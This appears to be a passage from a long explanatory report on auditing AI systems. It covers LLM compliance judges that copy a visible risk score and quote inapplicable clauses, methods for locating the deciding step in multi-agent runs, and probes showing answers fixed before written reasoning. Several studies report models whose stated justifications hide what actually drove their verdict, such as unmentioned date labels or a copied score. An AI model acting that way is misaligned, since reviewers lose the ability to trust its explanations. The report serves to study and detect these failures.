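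A controlled test on 24 Bitcoin transactions confirmed the cause. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off part of the judge's instructions, neither Llama 8B nor the larger Qwen2.5 14B gave a valid verdict in any of its 720 calls. With 8,192 tokens, Llama 8B answered, but its verdict followed the risk score. When the researchers also removed the score, the model flagged 89% of illicit transactions and 87% of lawful ones.

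### Changing the score and nothing else

To find out whether the judge used the evidence, Chaughule and colleagues gave it the same case twice, once with a risk score of 0.10 and once with 0.90. They measured

score effect = flag rate at 0.90 − flag rate at 0.10

A score effect of 100 percentage points means that the score alone determined the verdict. The test covered 76 bundles of evidence. Twenty-four applied an invented policy with known answers, and 24 came from Elliptic++. The other 28 described familiar laundering patterns in plain language and were arranged in matched pairs. The two bundles in each pair differed only in the facts that made one a violation.

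The researchers also tried two prompts. The pipeline's prompt instructed the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score, while a neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate. Each cell gives the score effect in percentage points, first under the pipeline prompt and then under the neutral one.

| Judge | Invented policy | Readable laundering cases | Bitcoin transactions |
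|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 / 43 | 96 / 48 | 100 / 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 / 12 | 15 / 5 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81 / 15 | 86 / 9 | 100 / 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 / 0 | 42 / 10 | 100 / 0 |

Under the pipeline prompt, a judge that copies the score is partly following instructions, so the neutral prompt is a fairer test of anchoring, the pull of a visible number. With the neutral prompt, showing the score still raised Llama 8B's flag rate on the readable cases by 48 points. The other three models' rates changed by only 5 to 10 points, which suggests that they were using the evidence.

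On the Bitcoin transactions, Llama 70B followed the score every time under both prompts. Qwen 14B's zero rate of following the score under the neutral prompt doesn't show independence, because the model never flagged anything.

In the hardest version, the score contradicted readable evidence. A clear violation came with a score of 0.10, or a compliant case with 0.90. The standard judge followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, compared with 42% for Qwen 14B and 16% for Llama 70B.

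The researchers then varied the score shown to the judge on the full set of 120 cases. Llama 8B flagged nothing at 0.1 or 0.3, 15% of samples at 0.5, and everything at 0.7 or above. It therefore flagged none of the hard cases because their scores were low. With higher scores, it would have flagged those transactions whether they were lawful or illicit.

The judge depended almost entirely on the score, yet changing that score moved the probability of a final flag by only 0.037. The judge had almost no influence on the outcome because the gate let through just 32 of 600 flags. The harm is mainly to people who take the judge's justification for the reason a case was flagged.

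### Real quotations from the wrong rule

The judge's citations were also a poor guide to its reasoning. Chaughule and colleagues kept the facts of each readable case but hid the score and replaced the clauses with ones about a different kind of laundering. The standard judge still flagged 90% of the violations, compared with 100% with the correct clauses. Llama 70B flagged at least 97%. Only Qwen 14B with the neutral prompt flagged far fewer, dropping from 99% to 41%.

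Those flags correctly identified violations but gave the wrong legal basis. Llama 70B quoted an inapplicable clause word for word in 103 of its 138 flags, and Llama 8B did so in 50 of 123. Every quotation passed the pipeline's citation check, which only confirms that the quoted words appear in the retrieved text.

Even stronger models have trouble checking whether a citation applies. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that frontier models accepted 40% to 63% of legal citations that discussed the right topic but made a different point. According to *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a citation is faithful only if the model relied on the source it cites. The swapped clauses also test for this, and most of the judges failed that test.

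### Hiding the score from the judge

Removing the score from the judge's prompt is the obvious remedy, but the evidence still gave the score away.

Chaughule and colleagues tested this by predicting whether a case was high- or low-scoring from the form of its evidence file. The best predictors were the number of wallet lookups, the number of tool errors and whether the investigator had run out of steps. The prediction reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning it ranked a random high-scoring case above a random low-scoring one 80% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and shuffled labels gave 0.49.

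This shows that the score leaked, but the cause is less certain. High-scoring transactions might have more wallets to look up, in which case an investigator that never saw a score would leave some of the same clues. Rerunning the investigation without scores would distinguish between the two explanations.

The clause search had a similar problem. On the readable cases, the pipeline's queries found 14% of the relevant clauses, while queries based on the facts found 52%. The pipeline also retrieved the same clauses for a violation and its lawful counterpart, so the judge could not have used those clauses to tell the two apart.

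### Blind-first review and its cost

Chaughule and colleagues also tested a layout called blind-first, in which the judge receives no scores and the wallet rule runs separately. The case goes to a person if the judge and the rule disagree, or if the gate finds that the clauses don't support the judge's flag.

| Judge and layout | Lawful controls that reached a person | Illicit cases that reached a person |
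|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 50% | 35% |
| Llama 8B, blind-first | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 14B, original | 57% | 45% |
| Qwen 14B, blind-first | 73% | 100% |

In the original layout, lawful controls were more likely than illicit transactions to reach a reviewer. The blind-first layout sent all eight illicit cases to a reviewer, but with Llama it sent every other case too. With Qwen, about a quarter of the lawful controls did not reach a reviewer. Qwen flagged 72% of the high-scoring lawful cases and 37% of the low-scoring ones, although it was not given the scores.

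The review load would be heavy at realistic crime rates. If one transaction in 1,000 were illicit and Qwen sent 73% of lawful ones to a person, reviewers would read about 730 lawful cases for each illicit one. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer reviews because half the controls had high scores, but Qwen cleared only 42% of the low-scoring controls.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes several ways a reviewing model can be independent. One is context independence, where the reviewer sees the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. Blind-first applies a similar idea to the score, for the judge but not the investigator.

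Blind-first makes mistakes easier to locate. Without the score, Llama flagged every case, which showed that it had been using little besides the score.

### Two published systems

Chaughule and colleagues also made smaller checks on two systems built by other researchers. One, *OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025), looks for slow, stealthy cyberattacks in computer logs. A graph neural network, which learns from the connections between programs, files and network addresses, selects suspicious groups of events. A language model then writes an attack report on each group.

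The auditors bypassed the selection step and gave the language model all 26 candidate groups from one dataset, 18 of them benign. It described every one as an attack, as expected from instructions that presented the groups as detection alerts to summarise. But it still called all 26 malicious after the auditors removed that wording and asked for a verdict of malicious or benign. Only the graph network had been distinguishing attacks from harmless activity.

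The language model does contribute to a report's contents. Aly and colleagues found that, on one computer, it identified a malicious program and an attacker's server that the graph network had missed. But a reader can't treat a confident report as a second opinion on whether an attack took place.

*RiskTagger* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to trace stolen cryptocurrency. The model rates each address as high, medium, low or no suspicion. On 113 addresses, 84.1% of its ratings matched those of human experts, who co-wrote the paper. The published algorithm puts only high-risk addresses on its final list.

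The released code instead gives the label 1 to any address rated high, medium or low, and no label to an address rated "no suspicion". The label 0 comes only from a fixed rule that skips certain addresses.

Chaughule and colleagues ran this code on 20 addresses linked to the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit and 20 presumed harmless. Running the same inputs again changed the model's rating for 21 of the 40. Adding false high-risk tags also changed 21, so the tags had no visible effect beyond the model's ordinary inconsistency. The final label changed for at most one address in each group of 20.

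The language model's choice between high, medium and low suspicion makes no difference to the label, so the paper's conclusion that the mapping rule decides the label is correct for those three ratings. The model still makes one real decision, because it can keep an address out of the dataset by reporting no suspicion.

Both checks used a small local Llama model. Lin and colleagues used the much larger Qwen3-Max, which might give steadier ratings, although the code would discard the gradations anyway. The substitution matters less for OCR-APT, because Aly and colleagues tested a Llama 8B model and found that it identified nearly as many attack stages as GPT-4o-mini.

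### How far the audit reaches

The audit is a workshop paper that studies one pipeline in depth. Its judges were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, well below the strongest systems of 2026. Its authors wrote the readable cases themselves, and no compliance officers reviewed them. Some of the violations paraphrase the clauses they break, so real cases would be harder to read.

Eight illicit transactions are too few to estimate reliably how often the judge misses crime. A judge that catches three in ten illicit transactions would still miss all eight about 6% of the time. The later test had 26 illicit transactions, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate either, because the researchers chose only transactions with scores below 0.5. A judge that copies the score would clear all of those.

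The score-injection results are more reliable because each case is compared with itself and only one number changes. The 94% figure is specific to this pipeline's threshold and mix of cases. Raising the wallet threshold from 0.90 would reduce the override's share without improving the judge.

### Other judges that follow hints

Independent experiments have found that language-model judges respond to irrelevant hints, though less completely than the judge in the Bitcoin pipeline. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to mark 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the researchers added a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a score below the pass mark of 4, which was in fact a score they had drawn at random.

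Seven of the eight models gave lower marks on average with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's marks fell by 0.71 points, and the share of its evaluations that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had followed the score closely in the Bitcoin audit. How closely it follows a number probably depends on the task and the prompt, and the audit prompt had told it to use the score.

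The note contained an attempt number as well as a score. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, an earlier score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9. The model may have been reacting to being told that the text had failed before, regardless of the score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect on real compliance decisions about marketing messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an older classifier's mistakes when the prompt left out the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. Telling the model to ignore such information prevented the average loss of accuracy on messages the older classifier had got right. In a separate test of numerical marking, that instruction did not reduce the effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it.

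When labels on texts influence a language model's judgment, its written explanation rarely reveals it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models compare pairs of texts with false date labels. For creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text 71 percentage points more often when it was labeled 2025 and the second 1950 than when the labels were swapped, and it never mentioned the dates in its explanations. For factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

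Models also accept bad information from their tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted tool results. When the tool was web search, the models adopted the corrupted result 68% of the time. Some did so after questioning the result, or even stating the correct answer, in their reasoning.

It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a graph neural network as a tool and found that stronger models copied its output more completely. That agrees with Llama 70B's results on the Bitcoin transactions but not with its results on the readable cases. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes a similar conflict in earlier research, where reasoning models showed less anchoring during price negotiations but anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models.

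Confidence may explain some of the difference. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted a misleading number when they were confident, even if they were wrong, and followed it when they were unsure. A model given a list of unnamed Bitcoin features has little basis for confidence.

### When deferring is reasonable

Chaughule and colleagues accept that a judge may be right to defer to the transaction detector, which has an AUC of 0.87 and uses features the judge cannot interpret. A person in that position would probably trust the detector too. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) supports this, at least for money-laundering alerts. A language model working alone scored 0.41 on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, while a graph neural network scored 0.56.

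This defence doesn't cover the cases where the judge followed the wrong score despite contrary evidence it could read. It also doesn't justify presenting the result as an independent judgment. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 high-scoring transactions are illicit. An independent judge that flags 60% of the illicit transactions and 20% of the lawful ones would flag 120 illicit and 160 lawful transactions, so a flagged transaction would have a 43% chance of being illicit. A judge that copies the score would flag all 1,000, and the chance would stay at 20%. A compliance officer who sees the detector and the judge agree needs to know whether the judge assessed the transaction independently or copied the score.

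In scam and phishing detection, the language model mainly explains a label that another component produced. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) points out that ordinary tests of the label's accuracy therefore don't show whether the explanation directs a reviewer to the right evidence.

When the language model defers completely, the system also loses whatever the model could add. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, a system that combined a language model with retrieved evidence and validation checks reached an F1 of 0.62, higher than either the graph network or the language model alone.

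## Finding the deciding step in a chain of agents

In the pipelines described so far, designers fixed most of the order in which components run. In a multi-agent system, language models choose much of that order during the run. An agent here is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools, such as a web browser. One agent writes a plan, another searches, another calculates, and each works from the messages and tool results of earlier steps. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a fixed team of specialists, while Captain-Agent assembles a new team for each task. In both systems, one agent acts at a time, so each run produces a numbered log of steps.

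A mistake at one step in such a log can persist through many later steps. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. A piece of code returned the correct pair, Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later steps carried the wrong pair into the answer. Someone who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect the agent that misread the result.

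### Two definitions of the deciding step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the deciding step by correction. Take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later steps adjust. If the run now succeeds, that mistake was decisive. Several mistakes may pass this test, so the definition picks the earliest:

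deciding step = smallest t such that correcting the mistake at step t turns failure into success

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return instead:

deciding step = smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t fails

They add that if a later agent has the job of catching mistakes, the run remains recoverable until that agent fails to catch the mistake, and the blame falls on that step.

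Suppose the online shop asks a team of agents what percentage of the kettles it sold last year were returned. The shop sold 2,100 kettles and customers returned 84, so the correct answer is 4%.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the sales and returns figures |
| 2 | Searcher | Reports 84 returns but misreads the sales as 1,200 |
| 3 | Calculator | Divides 84 by 1,200 and gets 7% |
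| 4 | Writer | Drafts a reply that gives 7% |
| 5 | Checker | Should compare the draft with the sales table, but approves it without looking |
| 6 | Writer | Sends the reply |

A reader of the output sees the error at step 6. Under the correction definition, the deciding step is step 2. Correcting the checker at step 5 would also have rescued the run, but step 2 comes earlier. The calculator and the writer properly handled what they received. Under the no-return definition, the deciding step is step 5, the last chance to catch the wrong figure, because no later step consults the sales table.

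An engineer should start with the searcher to reduce the number of wrong figures entering the system, or with the checker to reduce the number reaching the customer. The choice of definition also affects test scores, because a method that picks step 2 is correct under only one of the two definitions.

Both definitions have problems. The correction definition depends on what counts as a mistake. If any better action counts as a correction, step 1 qualifies too, because the planner might have prevented the failure by asking two agents to look up the sales independently. The no-return definition is almost impossible to satisfy literally, because a language model's output is partly random and the writer might type 4% by accident at step 6. The rule about roles avoids that problem but ignores how good the checker is. Under it, a checker that notices one wrong figure in a hundred removes the blame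 from the searcher as completely as a reliable one does.

### How well models read logs

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems: 126 teams that Captain-Agent had generated, plus Magentic-One. The tasks were real-world questions that required searching and reasoning. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. This took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then had language models try the same task in three ways:

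- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **By halving.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

Either method can fail on the kettle log. A model that reads step by step may accept the figure of 1,200 sales because it is plausible. A model that halves the log may notice the checker's lapse, choose steps 4 to 6 and never return to step 2.

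The best accuracy was 53.5% in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one log, so a model can name the right agent but the wrong step. On short logs, guessing the step can work as well as reading the log. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), picking a step at random was right 19.1% of the time on the generated teams, while the three ways of reading the log were right 15.9% to 17.8% of the time.

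By October 2026 the scores had risen considerably. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and a software-engineering agent.

| Method | Failures tested | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One (58) | 74.1% | 32.8% |
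| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, generated teams (126) | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, reading only | TraceElephant (220) | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, reading and re-running | TraceElephant (220) | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In Liao and colleagues' combined results on Who&When, their method identifies the right agent about 69% of the time and the right step only about 45% of the time. These may not be the highest figures, since *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best step accuracy of any method it compared on both benchmarks. On Who&When, its step accuracy is higher than the next-best method's by 5.65 percentage points on the generated teams and 9.19 on Magentic-One.

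Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but newer models don't necessarily do better. With three more recent open-weight models, their method found the step in 25% to 29% of the Magentic-One failures and about 40% of the others. Training a specialised model seems to help more. In *ASCon*, which used a different dataset, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) located 63.3% of the faulty steps with a trained model and 32.7% with the general model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

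Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that the missing inputs prevent developers from reliably attributing at least 21% of the failures. In the kettle log, a reader who can't see the sales table can't tell whether the searcher misread it or the table was wrong. TraceElephant records the inputs. When the researchers removed them, along with the descriptions of the system, the accuracy of their best reading method fell from 30% to 17% for steps and from 66% to 54% for agents.

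Early mistakes are hard to find even with complete logs. In Magentic-One, accuracy at identifying the deciding step was 8% when that step fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, while a late mistake often leaves an obvious contradiction nearby.

Both definitions concern what would have happened in a different run, but the experts who labelled the two benchmarks worked from the logs. The scores therefore measure agreement with the experts' reading of the logs, and a method that found the true cause by experiment would be marked wrong wherever the experts had misread a log. The experts don't always agree with each other either. On TraceElephant, agreement between their first independent labels was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected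 by chance.

In a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, researchers caused the failures by injecting errors, so they know what they changed. According to *DeFA* (2026), some of the benchmark's runs still have several acceptable answers.

### Modelling how errors spread

Liao and colleagues' method first uses a language model to convert the log into a graph that shows which earlier steps each step took information from. It follows these links back from the final answer, where the failure becomes visible. It then goes through the linked steps in order and labels each one by whether it introduced, passed on, changed or corrected an error. In the kettle log, it would mark step 2 as a source and steps 3 and 4 as carriers.

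Some failures don't trace back to a wrong fact. For example, agents may search for the same missing page ten times without changing their approach. The method looks for such loops separately and selects the step that started or sustained each one. It produces at most four candidate steps, then uses a model to judge which repair would have made the run succeed. Without the search for loops, step accuracy on the generated teams fell from 50% to 33%.

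The model only predicts the answer to that last question, and nobody runs the repaired version to test the prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that the checker would have caught a different error, nothing in the method will correct the mistake.

Guo and colleagues examine the handoff between two steps. They judge whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one, because knowing that the writer relied on the calculator doesn't show which of them went wrong. On 1,228 failed runs, their method was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more accurate than all-at-once reading at identifying the step. Information about which agent relied on which gave mixed results by itself, and adding the judgments about how agents used the information raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points.

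Jin and colleagues record a language model's internal activations at each step as it reads the log. They train a smaller network to recognise the patterns that accompany a deciding error, partly by comparing the activations with the average from successful runs. This avoids generating a long written analysis, but it produces a ranking of steps with no explanation that an engineer could check.

### Letting agents audit one another

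The agents that did the work may have information that an outside reader misses. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has each agent review its own part of the run, note anything suspicious about the others and then vote privately on which components failed. These components can be software, hardware or people as well as agents. This protocol beat a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50 percentage points.

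The researchers had also tried letting the agents read each other's reports and question one another before voting. Sharing reports made the agents agree on a culprit, often the wrong one, and questioning did not recover the lost accuracy.

A majority vote is more reliable when the agents judge independently. If seven agents each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right 71% of the time. If six of them copy the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time, yet the unanimous vote looks more convincing. Real agents fall in between, since agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes even when they don't communicate. The votes also identify only a component, so an engineer still has to find the deciding step.

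### Re-running the system with a step changed

A direct test is to change the suspected step and run the system again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) holds that this second run must be carried out, not just predicted.

As in the Bitcoin audit, the engineer needs to keep the earlier part of the run fixed. Otherwise, *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) points out, the earlier agents will write different reports, which could change the outcome even without the engineer's change. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes how to prevent this. The software restarts the system, checks that each early request to a model or tool matches the record, and answers it with the recorded result. At the chosen step, it inserts the change, and the system runs live from there.

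Even an unchanged step needs testing, because a failed run may succeed on a second attempt by luck. *MASIF* (2026) therefore compares replays that repair a step with replays that keep the original:

effect of the repair = share of failures rescued with the repair − share rescued without it

In one of seven set-ups, replaying the failed runs without changes fixed 42.1% of them, and the repairs had no clear additional benefit. The repairs helped substantially in four of the other six. The share of failures fixed by chance varies widely between systems. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites an earlier study in which unguided reruns fixed only 6.9% of failures.

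Suppose the shop's engineers replay the kettle log twenty times from each point.

| Steps kept as recorded | Correct answers in 20 replays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 1–2 | 8 |
| 1–3 | 8 |
| 1–4 | 8 |
| 1–5 | 0 |

The success rate falls from 90% to 40% at step 2 and from 40% to zero at step 5, so the searcher's mistake did slightly more damage than the checker's. Neither definition could show this, because each names only one step. If correcting the sales figure at step 2 gives 19 correct answers in 20, the correction accounts for 11 of them, because the 40% success rate would have given 8 without it.

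The replays can't prove that every continuation after step 5 fails. If each replay had a 14% chance of success, all twenty would still fail about 5% of the time.

A successful repair at one step doesn't prove that the agent there was at fault either. Telling the writer at step 4 that the correct figure is 4% would fix the run, even though the writer made no mistake. *ReplayRCA* therefore gives credit for an intervention that works and acknowledges that it may not target the earliest cause. Even with re-running, someone has to read an agent's instructions and inputs to decide whether it failed at its job.

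### Cost and accuracy of the two approaches

Reading the log takes far fewer model calls than replaying the run. An all-at-once reading takes one call, though the log may be long. The Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant averaged about 29 model calls. Replaying such a run twenty times from every step would take about 8,000 calls, not counting tool use. Replaying from three suspected steps near the middle would take about 900, or twice that with unchanged replays for comparison. It therefore makes sense to read the log first and replay only from the most likely steps.

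Chen and colleagues did this with up to three candidates per failure. They altered the input to the suspected step so that the agent would avoid the mistake, then checked whether the next three steps improved. On TraceElephant, this raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or from 67 correct steps out of 220 to 73. The gain is small partly because the candidates came from reading, so steps the reader missed were never tested. The experts' labels also came from reading, which may hide some of the benefit. The replays stopped after three steps, so they could show that a change improved the agents' behaviour over those steps but not that it would have made the run succeed.

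Other evidence is more favourable to experiments. *VERSE* (2026) re-ran recorded coding tasks and found that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step responsible, concluding that "localization needs execution". It counted a repair only if a second replay also solved the task, which guards against some lucky successes.

Exact replay isn't always possible. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) could reproduce 80 of 111 real coding runs exactly. The other 31 printed values that differed each time, such as random tokens, and the paper excluded them because continuing from a different state would measure a different history. Runs that use live websites or take actions such as sending an email would be harder to replay, since the site may have changed and sending an email can't be undone.

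### Can engineers take a random chain apart?

Some researchers doubt that the contributions of individual models in a chain of language models can be separated. *Asking Questions the Right Way*, the paper on the eight-agent prompt-writing system, argues that a pipeline resists "clean decomposition" when each stage is random and the stages are tuned together for a subjective outcome.

The deciding step is hard to find in this system. One agent tidies the user's request, another searches for good practice and a third questions the user. A fourth drafts an ideal answer, a panel of models scores it, a sixth agent turns the criticism into instructions and a seventh writes the prompt. An eighth can convert the prompt's format. In one of the four trial sessions, the questioning agent warned that a travel budget was too small for two people, and the user changed the plan to a trip for one. The final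 prompt depended on the warning, the user's response and how the later agents used that response.

The panel's average score rose from 3.97 out of 10 for the draft to 9.27 for the finished prompt. The draft was an answer, but the panel marked it against a list of things a prompt should contain, so a low score was predictable. The increase is therefore weak evidence of what any one agent contributed.

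Randomness prevents certainty about a single run, but average effects can still be measured. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step many times from the same agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. When the effects of several steps depend on each other, it uses Shapley values to divide credit among them. Its validation used artificial cases with known answers, so its accuracy on real systems is less certain. *Asking Questions the Right Way* similarly concludes that the difficulty of finding the deciding step in its own system is a reason to run ablations, and that claims should be about the whole pipeline until someone does.

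Such a study would be feasible. With twenty tasks and five repetitions, removing one agent at a time would take 900 runs, including those of the full system, and testing all 256 combinations would take 25,600. Part of the objection still holds, because when agents depend on each other, the credit each one gets varies with the formula and the stand-in outputs. Sessions with people are also harder to repeat than software runs, because a user who has already answered the questions knows more about the task the second time.

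### Runs that succeed

Nearly all of this research explains failures. Who&When and TraceElephant contain only failed runs, and under Jin and colleagues' definition, a successful run has no root cause. This can mislead engineers about a component's value. In the twenty kettle replays that kept the searcher's mistake, the checker caught it 8 times and missed it 12. A method that examines only failures would count the 12 wrong answers against the checker and leave out the 8 correct ones. An engineer relying on that method might remove the checker and lose those 8 correct answers as well.

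*VERSE* is a partial exception. It shortened 299 successful coding runs by removing steps, and accepted a shorter version only if it still solved the task. This identifies a set of steps sufficient for success, although a different set might also have worked. It also injected faults into successful runs to test whether the outcome depended on individual steps.

Many decisions that people want explained are neither successes nor failures in the benchmarks' sense. When the refund desk's override refuses a claim with a score of 0.93, the pipeline has worked as designed. There is no failure for a failure-attribution method to trace, but the customer still wants to know what led to the refusal.

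## Inside a single model: answers fixed before the written reasoning

When a customer with a low fraud score claims on day forty, the judge, a single language model, determines the outcome by refusing the claim. Such models often write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The model may have settled on a refusal before it wrote the first word of that text, much as the fraud score settled the kettle claim before the judge ran. Someone who looks for the moment of decision in the logged reasoning may therefore be looking too late in the process.

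### How a choice can exist before any word expresses it

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention heads and an MLP layer add their results to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

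The judge has therefore run the whole claim through every layer before it writes its first word. Its activations then contain thousands of numbers, far more than it needs to choose an opening word such as "The". Some of them may encode that the claim is too late, and later positions can use that information through attention. A reader can't tell this from the first word, because "The" could begin an argument for either verdict.

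A single run can complete only a limited number of dependent steps, though, because each layer works with what the layers below it have computed. A longer calculation has to continue in the text, where each written token becomes input for the next run. In one run, a model can probably recognise that day forty is past a thirty-day limit, but it is much less likely to work out a refund with two discounts, a delivery charge and a partial return.

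### A rhyme chosen in advance

When a model writes rhyming verse, it can choose the last word of a line before it writes the line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its activations already contained representations of "rabbit" and "habit", both of which rhyme with "grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, it ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a different line that ended in "green".

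The model therefore chose the words in the middle of the line partly to lead to a word it had already selected. That word was not final, since a second candidate was active and the researchers could replace both. The plan also covered only one short line, whereas a model that writes several hundred words of reasoning before a verdict has much more opportunity to change that verdict.

### Reading a choice with a probe

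A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions after the prompt "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at that final colon and sorted them by the answer the model eventually gave:

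direction = average activations before a "yes" − average activations before a "no"

For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations align with this direction. The researchers scored the probe by AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

They also tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. For 50 correct answers from each model on each task, they replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or an edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

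| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed with reasoning removed | Answers changed with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes' AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer for each combination. The probes did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 65.4% on that task without written reasoning and 89.6% with it.

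Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models, which developers train to deliberate at length before answering. Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B each received requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, with a list of software tools, and had to either call a tool or respond without one. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes predicted the model's choice with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

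The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to near-perfect accuracy by the end. Probe readings taken before the reasoning matched those taken at the end in over 80% of cases, but may have differed in up to a fifth.

### Predictable early, but not necessarily decided early

A probe can score very well even when the reasoning changes some answers. Suppose that before the judge writes anything, half of all claims have a 95% chance of refusal and the other half a 5% chance, and the reasoning then settles each verdict. A probe that detects these probabilities perfectly has an AUC of 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.95, even though no verdict was certain in advance and the reasoning reverses the more likely verdict for one claim in twenty.

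The probe may also be picking up information about the question rather than a decision. Some When2Call requests come with an empty list of tools, so anyone who noticed this could predict that the model would not call one, just as the customer's claim form allowed a prediction at the refund desk. Cox and colleagues' own analysis supports this possibility. When they converted their probe directions into words, they tended to get general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels. A model that represents something as impossible has most of the information it needs to answer, but it may not yet have settled on an answer.

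The anachronism task shows the difference most clearly. In one question, the model had to say whether a sentence about a man speaking into his iPhone at Iwo Jima contained an anachronism. On this task, the probes were almost perfect and removing the reasoning changed few answers, but wrong reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. The answer was therefore still open by the no-return definition used for chains of agents, because some continuations led to a different answer. Cox and colleagues describe the answer as formed early but "held defeasibly".

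Removing the written reasoning had little effect because the early leaning and the reasoning normally support the same answer, and either may be enough to produce it. Removing the judge has no effect on a high-scoring claim on day forty for the same reason. Only a test in which the leaning and the reasoning support different answers can show that the reasoning had any influence on the answer.

A low probe score is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't prove that the written reasoning was necessary. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B's probe reached only 0.69, but removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers tested. The model may have held the answer in a form that a simple probe could not read, or worked it out in the few tokens between the colon and the answer.

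### What steering adds

A probe only observes. To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers use steering, which changes the activations while the model runs:

new activations = original activations + α × direction
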